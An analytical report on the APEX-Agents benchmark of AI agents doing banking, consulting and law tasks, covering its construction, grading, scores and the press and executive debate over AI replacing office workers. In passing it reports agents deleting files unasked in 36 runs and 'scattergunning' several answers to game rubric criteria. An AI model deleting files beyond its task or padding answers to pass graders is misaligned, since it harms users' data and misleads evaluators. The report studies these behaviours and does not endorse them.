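# APEX-Agents and the Debate over AI Replacing Office Workers

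## What APEX-Agents tests and what it found in January 2026

APEX-Agents is a benchmark (a fixed test for comparing AI systems) with tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. When the company Mercor published it in January 2026, the best system completed 24% of the tasks at the first attempt. Some reporters took this as a sign that office workers were safe for the time being, including Urwin (2026) in *Your Job Is Still Safe From AI Agents — for Now*. Their view contradicted predictions, such as those attributed to Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, that AI would soon take over much of this work. By November 2026, the top score on a revised version of the test was 84%. Mercor pays human professionals to help AI developers train and evaluate their models, and its investors valued it at $20 billion in November 2026, according to its chief executive, Foody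 (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as opening a file, reading a table and running a calculation. Knowledge work, such as that of lawyers, analysts and accountants, consists mainly of handling information. People often confuse task automation, in which AI does a piece of work that a person did before, with job replacement, in which an employer needs fewer people in an occupation because of AI. A score on APEX-Agents is direct evidence about task automation, but drawing conclusions about job replacement from it takes further argument.

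### How Mercor built the test

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark in *APEX-Agents*. They criticize earlier tests of AI agents as narrow and contrived, and aimed to build one closer to professionals' daily work. They began by surveying professionals from Mercor's own pool of contractors. The 227 respondents were 58 financial and investment analysts, 77 management consultants and 92 lawyers, with an average of 10.8 years of experience. Respondents estimated how they divided their time and described their core activities in their own words. The researchers sorted those descriptions by hand into 18 categories and gave the results to the people who would write the tasks.

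The next step was to build the worlds, which are simulated project workspaces with files, emails, chats and applications. Most of their content comes from people acting out a job. Experts first wrote a scenario modelled on projects from their own careers. In one, consultants from NorthPoint Strategy Partners help a company called PureLife Wellness decide which foreign markets to enter over the next five years. A team of experts then took roles such as partner, associate and analyst, with one person playing the customer, and spent 5 to 10 days delivering the project. They messaged each other, did the research, and produced the spreadsheets, reports and slides that a client would expect. Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents*, add that the teams worked in Google Workspace, that the file-storage company Box advised on what a real company's file system looks like, and that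 the legal-AI company Harvey commented on the law worlds.

This produced 33 worlds (10 for banking, 11 for consulting, 12 for law) with an average of 166 files each. Twenty-two contain only fictional companies, nine put real companies into fictional situations, and two have some of each. Every world has nine applications, including mail, chat, a calendar, spreadsheets and a tool for running code, and two of the banking worlds also have financial databases. The designers deliberately left clutter in place. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes duplicate files and half-finished projects that have nothing to do with the task. Mercor turned off web search so that scores would not depend on the day someone ran the test, and put every file a task requires inside its world.

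The experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each job, with between 8 and 20 to a world. An agent receives its task as a single message and cannot ask anything back. Brand and Burnham summarise three of them:

- Work out the present value of payments to shareholders if a certain company converts into a real estate investment trust.
- Decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under the European Union's privacy law.
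- Find out which employees of a food manufacturer are most ready for a digital training programme.

The most common type of law task is legal research, with 47 tasks. In banking, the most common type is sensitivity analysis, which measures how far a valuation moves when an assumption changes, with 46 tasks, followed by company valuation models with 42. Of the 480 tasks, 422 require only a written reply, and the other 58 require the agent to create or edit a spreadsheet, document or presentation. The task writers estimated that an experienced professional would need an average of 1.82 hours per task, with averages ranging from 1.36 hours in banking to 2.40 in law. Other experts checked a fifth of the tasks by doing them from scratch.

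While writing, the experts could try a draft task on three AI agents (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) and revise it based on their responses. The tasks are therefore hard by design, at least for models of that time. They also aren't a random sample of a banker's or a lawyer's work, so a score of 24% doesn't mean that AI could do 24% of that work.

The experts wrote a grading rubric for each task, made up of criteria, which are short statements that are either true or false of an agent's output. Rubrics have between 1 and 10 criteria, with an average of 4.06. Banking tasks average 2.93 because many of them ask for a single number. The experts included only requirements without which the work would be incomplete. They also wrote a model answer to every task and checked it against the rubric by hand. The 256 experts who contributed had an average of 12.9 years in their professions.

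Mercor then released nearly all of this publicly. The terms on the dataset's public page, Mercor's *APEX–Agents*, allow anyone to download the tasks, files and answers to test a model, but forbid training on them. Mercor also has a commercial interest in the results. On its page for the benchmark, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, it offers to license more than 50,000 tasks from the same network of experts. Poor results from the leading models can help advertise those tasks, and so can later improvement. This is a reason to look closely at the benchmark's design and grading, which Mercor has made unusually easy to inspect.

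### A short task, step by step

Vidgen and colleagues print one task in full, which they chose for its brevity. The task is to calculate KVUE's P/E ratio to two decimal places, using the implied share price from the DCF model and the diluted earnings per share from the annual financials dated 23 December 2025.

KVUE is the stock symbol of Kenvue, a consumer-health company. A price-earnings (P/E) ratio is the price of one share divided by the company's yearly profit per share, so nearly all the effort goes into finding the right price and profit figures.

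To get the price, the agent has to search the folders for the workbook that contains the discounted cash flow (DCF) model. The model values a company by forecasting the cash it will generate and converting those future sums into today's money. Subtracting what the company owes (net of its cash) from that value and dividing by the number of shares gives the implied share price, which is what a share should be worth if the forecast is right. The same world also contains Kenvue's stock market price, and an agent that uses that figure instead will get the wrong answer even if it divides correctly.

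To find the profit, the agent has to open the annual financials with the right date, go to the right year and read off diluted earnings per share. "Diluted" means the calculation counts the extra shares that would exist if holders of stock options and similar rights used them. Company accounts list this figure near basic earnings per share, and the two are easy to mix up.

The rubric for this task has one criterion, that the answer states a ratio of 32.38. In other tasks built on the same model, the implied share price is about $17.49, so earnings are about $0.54 a share. An agent can also go wrong by rounding the price too early, because 17.49 divided by 0.54 gives 32.39, which does not match. It has to divide the unrounded price from the spreadsheet, and Mercor's standing instructions to every agent require exact values in calculations.

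Because this task has a single criterion, an agent that found both files and chose the right price but rounded too early would score zero. Many banking tasks are also graded on one final number but take more steps to reach it. In another task on the same Kenvue model, the agent must replace the 2029 sales growth forecast with a historical figure, reset the long-term growth rate using a government bond yield, and report the single resulting value, which will be wrong if the agent makes a mistake at any step.

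### Running and grading the agents

The January test covered eight models. Six were closed, or available only through their developers' services: Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro from Google DeepMind, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, and Grok 4 from xAI. Anyone can download the other two, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Each model attempted each task eight times, for a total of 30,720 runs.

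In each run, the model repeatedly checks the current state, reasons about what to do, and uses one or more tools. Mercor counted a run as a failure if it went beyond 250 steps, because an agent that had taken that many was usually repeating itself without making progress. Brand and Burnham suspect that the set-up held the models back. Agents had to find and load most of their tools themselves, and many of the tools wrap well-known Python software in an unfamiliar syntax. A model could probably have used the original software more easily. Brand and Burnham expected models to do better in a simpler coding set-up, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, but this was an informed guess and they offered no scores to support it. If they were right, the January figures understate what the same models could do.

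Mercor used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning effort set to low, to judge whether the agents' outputs met the criteria. For each criterion, this judge model received the task, the agent's output and a log of the agent's changes to the files, and returned "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. The January scores are based on about 125,000 of these verdicts.

To check the judge's accuracy, Vidgen and colleagues had experts grade outputs from three of the models on 60 tasks without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with 98.5% of the experts' 747 labels. It passed 7 of the 535 criteria that the experts had failed (1.3%), and failed 4 of the 212 that the experts had passed (1.9%). Even rare errors add up within a task, since a pass requires every criterion. If the errors are independent, a fully correct output with four criteria would lose at least one of them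 about 7% of the time. That lowers a score in the twenties by one or two points, and undeserved passes offset a little of the loss. The judge's errors are therefore too small to change the general picture, but large enough to matter when two models are a point apart. The judge also graded every criterion correctly on Mercor's 480 model answers, but this was an easier test because experts had written those answers to fit the rubrics.

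Gemini 3 Flash judged the outputs and also ranked first among the agents tested. Language models may favour their own outputs, but Vidgen and colleagues argue that specific true-or-false criteria leave less room for this than vague questions about quality would, and that the judge never saw the steps an agent had taken. They also found that the judge wrongly passed one of 84 criteria on Gemini 3 Flash's own outputs, or 1.2%, which they call in line with the other agents. Across all 747 labels, it wrongly passed 7, or 0.9%. However, one error in 84 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 6%. Self-preference could therefore have decided which model came first, but it could hardly explain why every model scored under 25%, since it would have raised the top score.

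The criteria also had a weakness that agreement with human graders did not fix. They required only that the right answer be present, so an agent could gain by giving several answers to a task that has one. Mercor calls this scattergunning, and *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the revised test of September 2026 penalises it.

### The scores

The main measure is Pass@1, the share of tasks on which an agent meets every criterion in a single attempt. Mercor estimated it by calculating the agent's pass rate over eight runs of each task, then averaging across the 480 tasks. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent passes at least once in k attempts, with k set at 8 in January. Pass^k is the share that it passes on all k attempts, which measures consistency. The mean score is the average share of criteria met per task, which gives credit for partly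 correct work.

| Model | Pass@1 (95% confidence interval) | Pass@8 | Pass^8 | Mean score | Banking Pass@1 | Consulting Pass@1 | Law Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% (20.7–27.3) | 36.7% | 13.4% | 39.5% | 26.7% | 19.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% (19.8–26.2) | 40.0% | 11.0% | 38.7% | 27.3% | 22.7% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% (15.7–21.1) | 37.3% | 6.5% | 34.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 23.9% |
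| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% (15.5–21.3) | 34.0% | 8.8% | 34.8% | 21.6% | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% (15.4–21.3) | 31.0% | 7.7% | 32.9% | 27.3% | 12.3% | 15.3% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% (12.8–17.7) | 32.9% | 4.7% | 30.3% | 17.0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% (3.3–6.1) | 11.5% | 1.2% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 7.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% (2.9–5.2) | 14.4% | 0.3% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 8.0% |

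The confidence intervals show how much scores might vary with a different set of 480 similar tasks. Gemini 3 Flash might plausibly have scored anywhere from about 21% to 27%. Because all the models faced the same tasks, comparing them in pairs is more precise than checking whether their intervals overlap. Vidgen and colleagues did this with McNemar's test, which considers only the cases where one agent in a pair succeeded and the other failed, and corrected the results for the 28 comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 did not differ significantly, and both did significantly better than the other six models. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 did not differ significantly from one another. All six closed models did significantly better than the two downloadable ones, which did not differ significantly from each other.

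The ranking may be unfair to the three models that the experts had available while making the tasks harder. Those models scored between 18.3% and 18.4%, behind two models that the experts had not used. If people revise a task until a particular model fails it, that model will look worse against its rivals than it should. We can't tell from the scores how much of the gap comes from this. GPT-5.2 is also a later model than GPT-5, so it could be expected to score higher anyway.

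The scores for each job are less precise than the overall scores because each is based on 160 tasks, with a margin of error of about six points either way. Even so, five of the six closed models did worst in consulting. The most extreme case is GPT-5, which tied for the top score in banking at 27.3% but scored 12.3% in consulting. No model scored above 27.3% in any of the three jobs, so the low overall result is not due to one badly chosen field.

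### How the runs failed

Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0% of its runs and earned partial credit on 32.6%, meaning that the output met some of the criteria but not all. It met none of the criteria in 40.3% of runs and ran out of steps in 3.2%. The other closed models' results followed the same pattern, with fewer passes. Kimi K2 Thinking, unlike them, ran out of steps in 29.8% of its runs, often because it was repeating the same unproductive actions.

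The large share of zeros looks worse than it is, because over a third of the tasks give an agent little or no chance of partial credit. Of the 480 tasks, 92 have only one criterion, as in the Kenvue example, and another 79 have two. When Gemini 3 Flash did earn partial credit, its mean score implies that it met a little under half of the criteria on average. Vidgen and colleagues count such outputs as partially useful, but their usefulness depends on how quickly a person could find the faulty parts, which APEX-Agents does not measure.

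Foody and colleagues write that many agents fail more because they cannot handle ambiguity, find the right file or keep track of a long piece of work than because they lack capability. The published counts neither confirm nor refute this, since they sort failures by outcome rather than cause. One could also object that finding the right file is itself a basic capability in office work. The closest evidence comes from tasks that the same agent passed on some runs and failed on others. The successful runs took about six fewer steps and made about six fewer tool calls. Task difficulty cannot account for the difference, since the agent and task were the same, and Vidgen and colleagues suggest that the successful runs avoided fruitless loops. The causation could also run the other way, because an agent that happens to find the right file early has no reason to keep searching.

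Models that worked longer did not consistently score lower. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 54 steps a run and used about 5.3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), roughly five times as many as GPT-5.2, for a statistically equal score. Claude Opus 4.5 took 19 steps and used under half a million tokens. Kimi K2 Thinking took 92 steps and came last.

Agents scored lower on tasks that required a file than on those that required a message, and the drop was between 4.9% and 7.2% for the three models that scored highest on file tasks. Agents also deleted files in 36 of the 30,720 runs, although they were never asked to. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of these runs, and Claude Opus 4.5 for none. Deletions in about one run in 850 hardly affect the scores, but they could still matter to a firm that lost its documents.

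### What eight attempts add

A Pass@1 score of 24% could mean that the agent has roughly a one-in-four chance of completing any given task, or that it can do a quarter of the tasks and cannot do the rest. Pass@8 and Pass^8 help distinguish these two cases, which have very different consequences for anyone who wants to use such a system.

If every task had the same independent 24% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of failing all eight attempts would be 0.76 to the eighth power, or about 11%. The agent would then pass about 89% of the tasks at least once. The chance of passing all eight attempts would be 0.24 to the eighth power, or about 1 in 90,000, so Pass^8 would be practically zero. If the agent instead always passed the same 24% of the tasks and always failed the others, Pass@1, Pass@8 and Pass^8 would all be 24%.

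Gemini 3 Flash's actual figures were 36.7% for Pass@8 and 13.4% for Pass^8, much closer to the second case. It passed about 64 of the 480 tasks on all eight attempts and failed about 304 on all eight. On the remaining 112 or so, its average success rate was about 45%. Success depended mostly on the task, and retries helped little. The eighth attempt added no more than one percentage point to any model's Pass@8, whereas it would have added 3.5 points if every task had the same 24% chance of success.

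Vidgen and colleagues interpret the rise from Pass@1 to Pass@8, about 15 points for the leading agents, as showing that agents have the capability but use it inconsistently. This is a fair description of those 112 tasks, and a client would be unhappy with such inconsistency. Across all agents, 937 of the 3,840 agent-task combinations, or 24%, had at least one pass and at least one failure. In the rest, the agent got the same result in all eight runs, usually a failure.

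A common remedy for inconsistency is to run the agent several times and keep the best result. With eight runs per task, this would have raised the share of tasks Gemini 3 Flash completed in January 2026 from 24% to at most 37%, and only if someone could recognise the correct output among the eight. For GPT-5.2, the maximum was 40%.

Models with nearly the same Pass@1 can also differ in consistency. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were a tenth of a point apart on single attempts, but Gemini 3 Pro passed 37.3% of the tasks at least once and 6.5% every time, compared with 31.0% and 7.7% for GPT-5. Vidgen and colleagues found only limited differences in consistency between agents, which seems right for most of the field. Still, a buyer with staff who could check the work well would have had some reason to prefer Gemini 3 Pro, and a buyer without them some reason to prefer GPT-5.

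A model that fails a task eight times in a row may still be able to do it. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all eight about two times in three, so Gemini 3 Flash could occasionally do some of the 304 tasks. Others may have had no single correct answer, since Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original tasks were not specific enough.

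## The view that AI was not ready for office work

Mercor itself took this view when it launched the benchmark on 21 January 2026. Foody and colleagues wrote that "no model is ready to replace a professional end-to-end". News sites then reported the result as a setback for the idea that AI would soon take over office jobs.

There is a good argument that AI was not ready for office work. The people who wrote the tasks had done such work at firms such as McKinsey, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup, and Harvey confirmed to Mercor that the law tasks reflect what top lawyers do. The agents had to search cluttered folders, emails and chats for information, as an employee would. The assignments were not very long. Experts who had not written the tasks did 96 of them from scratch in an average of 1.37 hours each, less than the 1.70 hours estimated for those tasks. The best agent still failed about three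 times in four, and no agent completed more than 40% of the tasks even with eight attempts at each. A manager who gave such an agent a junior analyst's assignments would get most of them back wrong or incomplete, and would have to check them all to find the bad ones.

This is enough to support Mercor's sentence about replacing a professional end to end, because an agent that fails most assignments of an hour or two cannot do the whole job. A high score would be much weaker evidence that an agent could replace a professional, because a job includes client meetings and other things that the tasks leave out. But end-to-end replacement is a demanding standard. A bank could hire fewer analysts because of AI even if no model could do everything that one analyst does.

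The argument also lacks a human score for comparison. Vidgen and colleagues report how long the experts spent on the 96 tasks, and that about 10% of those tasks had a minor fault in the wording, rubric or labelling. They do not report how many of the experts' answers met every criterion. Professionals also misread dates and round too early, so their score would probably be below 100%. It is very unlikely to be near 24%, though, because one purpose of the exercise was to confirm that people could do the tasks.

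### How the press read the result

TechInformed, a business-technology site, contrasted the scores with Elon Musk's claim on the Moonshots podcast that AI could probably already do at least half of white-collar jobs. The benchmark counts heavily against this claim, because Musk was describing the AI available then, and the leading models failed most of the tasks. Geo News (2026) compared the scores with a prediction from about two years earlier, which it attributed to Nadella, that AI would soon start taking over office work. One month's scores can show that such a prediction has not come true yet, but they are poor evidence about the following year.

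Reporters also differed on how far off replacement was. Urwin, of the technology careers site Built In, put "for now" in the headline, called the benchmark a snapshot and thought that agents might soon reshape office work. Quinn, in *Can AI Agents Replace White-Collar Workers?*, an article for the technology site DIGIT, wrote that agents were "nowhere close to replacing human expertise". Both used the same results, and a single top score doesn't show how quickly agents are improving.

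The results table showed a possible trend, which neither of them mentions. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, passed 18.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.2, from December, passed 23.0%. Part of that gain may be an artefact, since the task writers had tried out drafts on GPT-5. Even at the full rate of nearly five points in four months, the top score would only have reached the thirties by the autumn. By late September the top score on the revised test was 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Quinn's "nowhere close" was a poor guide to how AI would do on the tasks, though it may still hold for the jobs.

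On Mercor's earlier benchmark, in which models answer without using tools, the top score in December 2025 was 67%, compared with under 25% for agents that had to work across several applications. TechInformed argued that this gap explains why companies' trials of agents often stall after a promising demonstration. It advised firms to give agents limited tasks that a person can review, such as drafting or calculating, and to keep people in charge of the overall workflow.

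The advice is sensible, but the comparison is loose because the two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as in the need for tools. The 24% also counts only the runs in which an agent met every criterion. If the 67% is an average share of criteria met, it should be compared with Gemini 3 Flash's mean score of 39.5%, which narrows the gap from 43 points to 27.5. Neither benchmark includes data from a company's trial of agents.

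Whether an agent saves time depends partly on how long people take to review its work. Urwin cites a study by the software company Workday in which 85% of participants saved up to seven hours a week with AI, while checking and correcting its output took up 37% of the time saved. Urwin presents this as a pitfall, but by these figures someone who saved seven hours would still keep about 4.4 of them.

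### Where the reports departed from the paper

The reports mostly got the top scores right or nearly right (Urwin rounded Gemini 3 Flash's 24.0% up to 25%), but they were less careful about what counted as a failure. Quinn correctly wrote that every agent scored zero in at least 40% of its runs, but left out the partly correct runs, which made up 32.6% to 35.1% of runs for the six closed models. Counting these and the passes, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each met at least one criterion in more than 56% of their runs. Quinn also included runs that reached the step limit among the zeros, whereas Vidgen and colleagues count them separately. Mercor had set that limit at 250 steps, so the agents had not exhausted "the steps it knew how to take", as Quinn wrote.

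Some smaller errors change how a reader would judge the test. Quinn wrote that professionals judged the accuracy of the responses, but they wrote the criteria and graded only a sample to check the judge model, which graded the rest. Quinn also said the best law score did not pass 25%, but Gemini 3 Flash reached 25.9%. Geo News described the tasks as genuine queries from lawyers, consultants and bankers, but professionals wrote them for the benchmark, mostly about fictional companies. It also placed every model below the top two "in the teens", though the two downloadable models both scored under 5%.

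Geo News departed furthest from the paper, reporting that the study had found AI to be more like an unreliable intern than an experienced professional. Neither the paper nor Mercor's launch post makes that comparison, although Foody has made a similar one. The paper describes the agents as capable but inconsistent, which is more favorable than most of the coverage.

The reports also repeated Foody's explanation of the failures. According to TechInformed, Foody told the news site TechCrunch that the biggest problem was "tracking down information across multiple domains", and Geo News likewise blamed a lack of context. The paper's data on tool use give this a little support. Listing files made up 16.7% of tool calls in successful runs and 12.3% in the others, so perhaps the agents that searched more did better. But successful runs tend to be shorter, and if every run begins with the same few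 searches, those searches make up a larger share of a short run even if they don't affect the result. The comparison also mixes easy tasks with hard ones.

None of the four articles mentions that the task writers could revise their drafts after watching models attempt them. This is probably the most important omission for readers worried about their jobs, because the tasks in an analyst's ordinary week are not revised this way.

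### From a legal question to a lawyer's job

Quinn quotes one of the law tasks at length. A company wants to compare two templates for a master supply agreement, the standing contract under which it would buy from a steel supplier called Acme. Acme imports steel from outside the US-Mexico-Canada free-trade area, so new tariffs are raising its costs, and the company asks how each template deals with the tariffs. The company is also considering giving Acme cash in return for a lien on its receivables, a claim on the money that Acme's customers owe. It wants to know whether this would expose it to claims from other creditors if Acme went bankrupt, and which template would give it more operational control.

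These last two questions are in tension. Under American law, if a lender unfairly uses its control over a failing borrower, a court may rank its claim behind those of other creditors. A good adviser would have to notice this without any hint from the request.

In January 2026 no model could answer such questions reliably, and the best passed about a quarter of the law tasks. An AI that could do so would be doing work that law firms charge for, but it would not necessarily replace many lawyers. Mercor describes a corporate lawyer as someone who drafts and reviews contracts and does legal research, but who also advises clients and works with partners on litigation and mergers.

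Mercor's survey of professionals gives a rough idea of how lawyers spend their time. The 92 lawyers surveyed spent half of their working time on core activities, and the rest went to meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. Research took 24.9% of the core time, reports and memos 16.4%, and contracts and other legal documents 14.7%. Together these three tasks make up 28% of a lawyer's working time, so 72% of the job would remain even if agents did them perfectly.

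That would not protect every lawyer, however. A firm with 100 lawyers, a fixed amount of work and complete freedom to share out what was left could manage with 72 of them, even though the AI could not do the whole job of any one lawyer. Fewer lawyers would be replaced if those who remained had to check the agents' answers, or if cheaper advice brought in more clients. The percentages are also the lawyers' own estimates, so 28% is only an illustration. Still, it shows how people can lose their jobs to an AI that falls well short of Mercor's end-to-end standard.

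### Doubts from outside the benchmark

Others had reached a similar view before APEX-Agents existed. At the start of 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produced. A year later, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argued that this had not happened.

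Newport starts with programming, where agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become good at multi-step problems. AI companies had reason to hope that this skill would carry over to other work, but in Newport's account it did not, and no equivalent product appeared there. One of Newport's examples is ChatGPT Agent, which spent fourteen minutes trying to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

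This evidence is independent of Mercor's choice of tasks and its grading, so it is a useful check on the benchmark, but it is much more limited. One bad run is little evidence of how often an agent fails, and one disappointing year is weak support for Newport's conclusion that "we actually don't know how to build" digital employees. Newport also urged readers to stop reacting to predictions and respond to what AI can do now. That is reasonable advice, but it favours the sceptics only while agents perform badly.

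The AI critic Gary Marcus told Newport that the language models underneath these agents would never deliver what the companies had promised. Urwin similarly argues that the models merely predict the next word and may soon reach a mathematical ceiling. These claims go far beyond saying that agents were not ready in January. Scores on APEX-Agents rose steeply during 2026, when they should have levelled off if a ceiling had been close.

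Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, expected slow progress on agents but did not claim that they would never work. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the industry was over-predicting and that "the decade of agents" was a more accurate description. Asked what would take a decade, he answered, "Actually making it work." He held agents to a high standard, that of an employee or intern whom a company would hire. Karpathy thought that people had yet to build an agent as good as an intern, whereas Geo News used an intern as an image of poor work.

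Karpathy also called the early agents extremely impressive and used them daily, though this is easy to miss in the coverage. The Information reported an estimate of "at least a decade" before AI could meaningfully automate entire jobs. In the exchange with Patel, the decade sounds more like a period of steady improvement than a wait. Fortune (2025) contrasted Karpathy's view with workers' growing anxiety about their jobs and quoted a post in which Karpathy asks for agents that make fewer assumptions and ask questions when they are unsure.

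APEX-Agents cannot show whether agents would ask for clarification, because it gives them no way to do so. A junior lawyer who was unsure what a partner meant would ask. One question might have prevented some of the failures that Foody attributes to ambiguity, in which case the January scores understate what the agents could have done in an office. Being able to ask would not have helped an agent that misread the request without noticing.

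Later in 2026, Newport made a different argument, suggesting that AI might transform jobs instead of taking them. This could be true even if agents became good at the tasks. By then, Altman had said he was "delighted" to be wrong about a "jobs apocalypse", and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was saying that AI would replace large parts of jobs and change what employees do.

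## The view that AI would soon do office work

### What Nadella said, and when

In a January 2026 report on APEX-Agents, TechCrunch wrote that nearly two years had passed since Nadella predicted that AI would replace knowledge work. That would date the prediction to early 2024, but Nadella is not known to have made it that year.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed AI with Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, at the forum's Davos meeting on 16 January 2024. According to the forum's transcript, Nadella said that "work artefacts and workflow are fundamentally going to change" as AI assistants spread, and he hoped this would help bring back economic growth of 2 to 3% a year after inflation. He thought AI might spread in five years or less, whereas cloud computing had taken 10 to 15. He also said that AI had removed the drudgery from programming and brought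 back the joy. At Davos a year earlier, he had said that a golden age of AI would redefine work, as reported in the World Economic Forum's *Satya Nadella Says AI Golden Age Is Here* (2023). None of these remarks is a prediction that AI would replace knowledge work.

A much closer match dates from February 2025, eleven months before APEX-Agents. In the interview *Satya Nadella*, Patel asked whether anything would ever automate all cognitive labour, meaning whatever a person can do on a computer. Nadella answered that "the knowledge work of today could probably be automated", just after warning Patel not to "conflate knowledge worker with knowledge work". If TechCrunch meant this exchange, it got the date wrong by about a year and left out the warning, which is the part that matters most to office workers. Nadella also gave no deadline, so a low score on APEX-Agents could not prove him wrong.

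### The work and the worker

Nadella imagined managing a huge number of agents, which would report exceptions to him and ask for instructions. Later in the interview, he gave the example of an agent sorting his email inbox, leaving him the higher-level task of reviewing the three drafts that mattered. Patel asked whether AI would eventually do this second task too. Nadella replied that it might, but then "there will be a third thing". Patel said that horses are still useful where cars can't go, but that people no longer employ millions of them. Nadella answered that people have valued this narrow kind of mental work for only about 200 years, and could come to value other kinds of human labour.

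History supports Nadella up to a point. Spreadsheets replaced much calculation by hand, and offices found other work for people. But new tasks protect workers only if people do them better or more cheaply than AI. If agents learn to review drafts as soon as that becomes a job, workers will need yet another task, and Nadella gave no reason why people would take it up before agents could. He came close to conceding this when he said that today's high-value labour might become a commodity, and that democracies could not function if only capital, not labour, earned a return.

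Nadella's reasons for expecting slow change are more convincing. Companies would have to rebuild their procedures around AI, much as they did when they stopped sending business forecasts by fax and interoffice memo and began editing spreadsheets shared by email. The law would also slow change because someone has to answer for the work, and Nadella thought no society would let a person avoid responsibility by saying "AI did that". This requirement protects the lawyer who signs an opinion much more than the associates who used to research it.

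Nadella also scorned AI companies' claims to have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at mental work in general. He called such claims "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark would be the world economy growing by 10% a year. By that standard, a score on APEX-Agents, whether 24% or far higher, would be weak evidence of AGI.

### From Davos to the buyouts

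*Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet is a challenge* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Nadella, back in Davos on 20 January 2026, the day before Mercor published the benchmark, told business leaders to change their workflows along with their technology. He compared the moment with the 1980s, when computers created knowledge work as a distinct class of work, and warned that large companies that adapted too slowly were "going to get schooled by someone small". Angelo also mentions a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 56% of companies reported getting nothing out of AI, and only 10 to 12% reported benefits to revenue or costs.

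If Nadella is right, much of that disappointment comes from how companies organise their work, and better models alone won't fix it. APEX-Agents can't test this because it deliberately uses ordinary, cluttered workspaces, while a company that followed Nadella's advice would tidy its folders before putting agents to work.

That week Nadella told workers to learn to use AI, as an earlier generation had to learn Excel and Word to stay employable (Business Today, *Davos 2026*, 2026). Later in the year he spoke more openly about people losing their jobs. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI is coming for your job* describes him as warning that displacement is imminent, but the words it quotes are milder and give no date: "I'm not saying there is not going to be displacement." He went on to say that the best protection was to understand the new tools and transform yourself.

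In June, Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, warned the industry against presenting AI as a way to eliminate jobs, because companies needed "social permission" from the public (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*). Microsoft has a commercial reason to prefer that message, since it sells much of its office software by the user, and a customer with fewer office workers may buy fewer licences. It also sells AI agents, which gives Nadella a reason to praise what they can do. His view that agents will do the work while the workers stay is probably sincere, but that outcome would also be the best one for Microsoft.

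On 26 October Microsoft offered buyouts to about 60,000 employees, roughly a quarter of its workforce, including people in finance and human resources. It expected fewer than 3,000 to accept. When an interviewer asked whether layoffs driven by AI might follow, Nadella replied that he wished he could say "it'll all be the same" but could not, according to Arshad (2026), in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company*. He said he wanted the company's 200,000 people to flourish and even grow in number, but in a different configuration.

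His model was the team behind Cowork, an AI agent in Microsoft's office programs, where 11 developers direct agents that do most of the building. It is hard to judge whether that is a small team without knowing how many developers a similar product used to need. Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, told Arshad that the buyout offer did not look like the start of major downsizing.

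Nadella made his firmest claim about the work itself on 6 December 2026, in an essay on the cost of AI, 22 months after saying that AI could probably automate knowledge work. *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that current models are already capable enough for much everyday office work, and that companies should ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before choosing one. For simple choices, Microsoft uses small programs that pick from a fixed set of options in milliseconds and determine whether to call a large model.

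### Predictions with deadlines

Other executives were bolder and attached dates, which makes their predictions easier to check.

| Who and when | Prediction | Tasks or jobs? | Deadline | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and change what companies produce | Unclear | End of 2025 | Passed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | Jobs | One to five years, so between May 2026 and May 2030 | Early date passed, late date still open |
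| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI, February 2026 | AI will perform at human level on most or all professional tasks and fully automate most of those done at a computer | Tasks | 12 to 18 months, so between February and August 2027 | Still open |

Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI". Windows Central prints his words in full, but its introduction turns his prediction about "most, if not all, professional tasks" into a claim that AI would automate "most, if not all" white-collar jobs.

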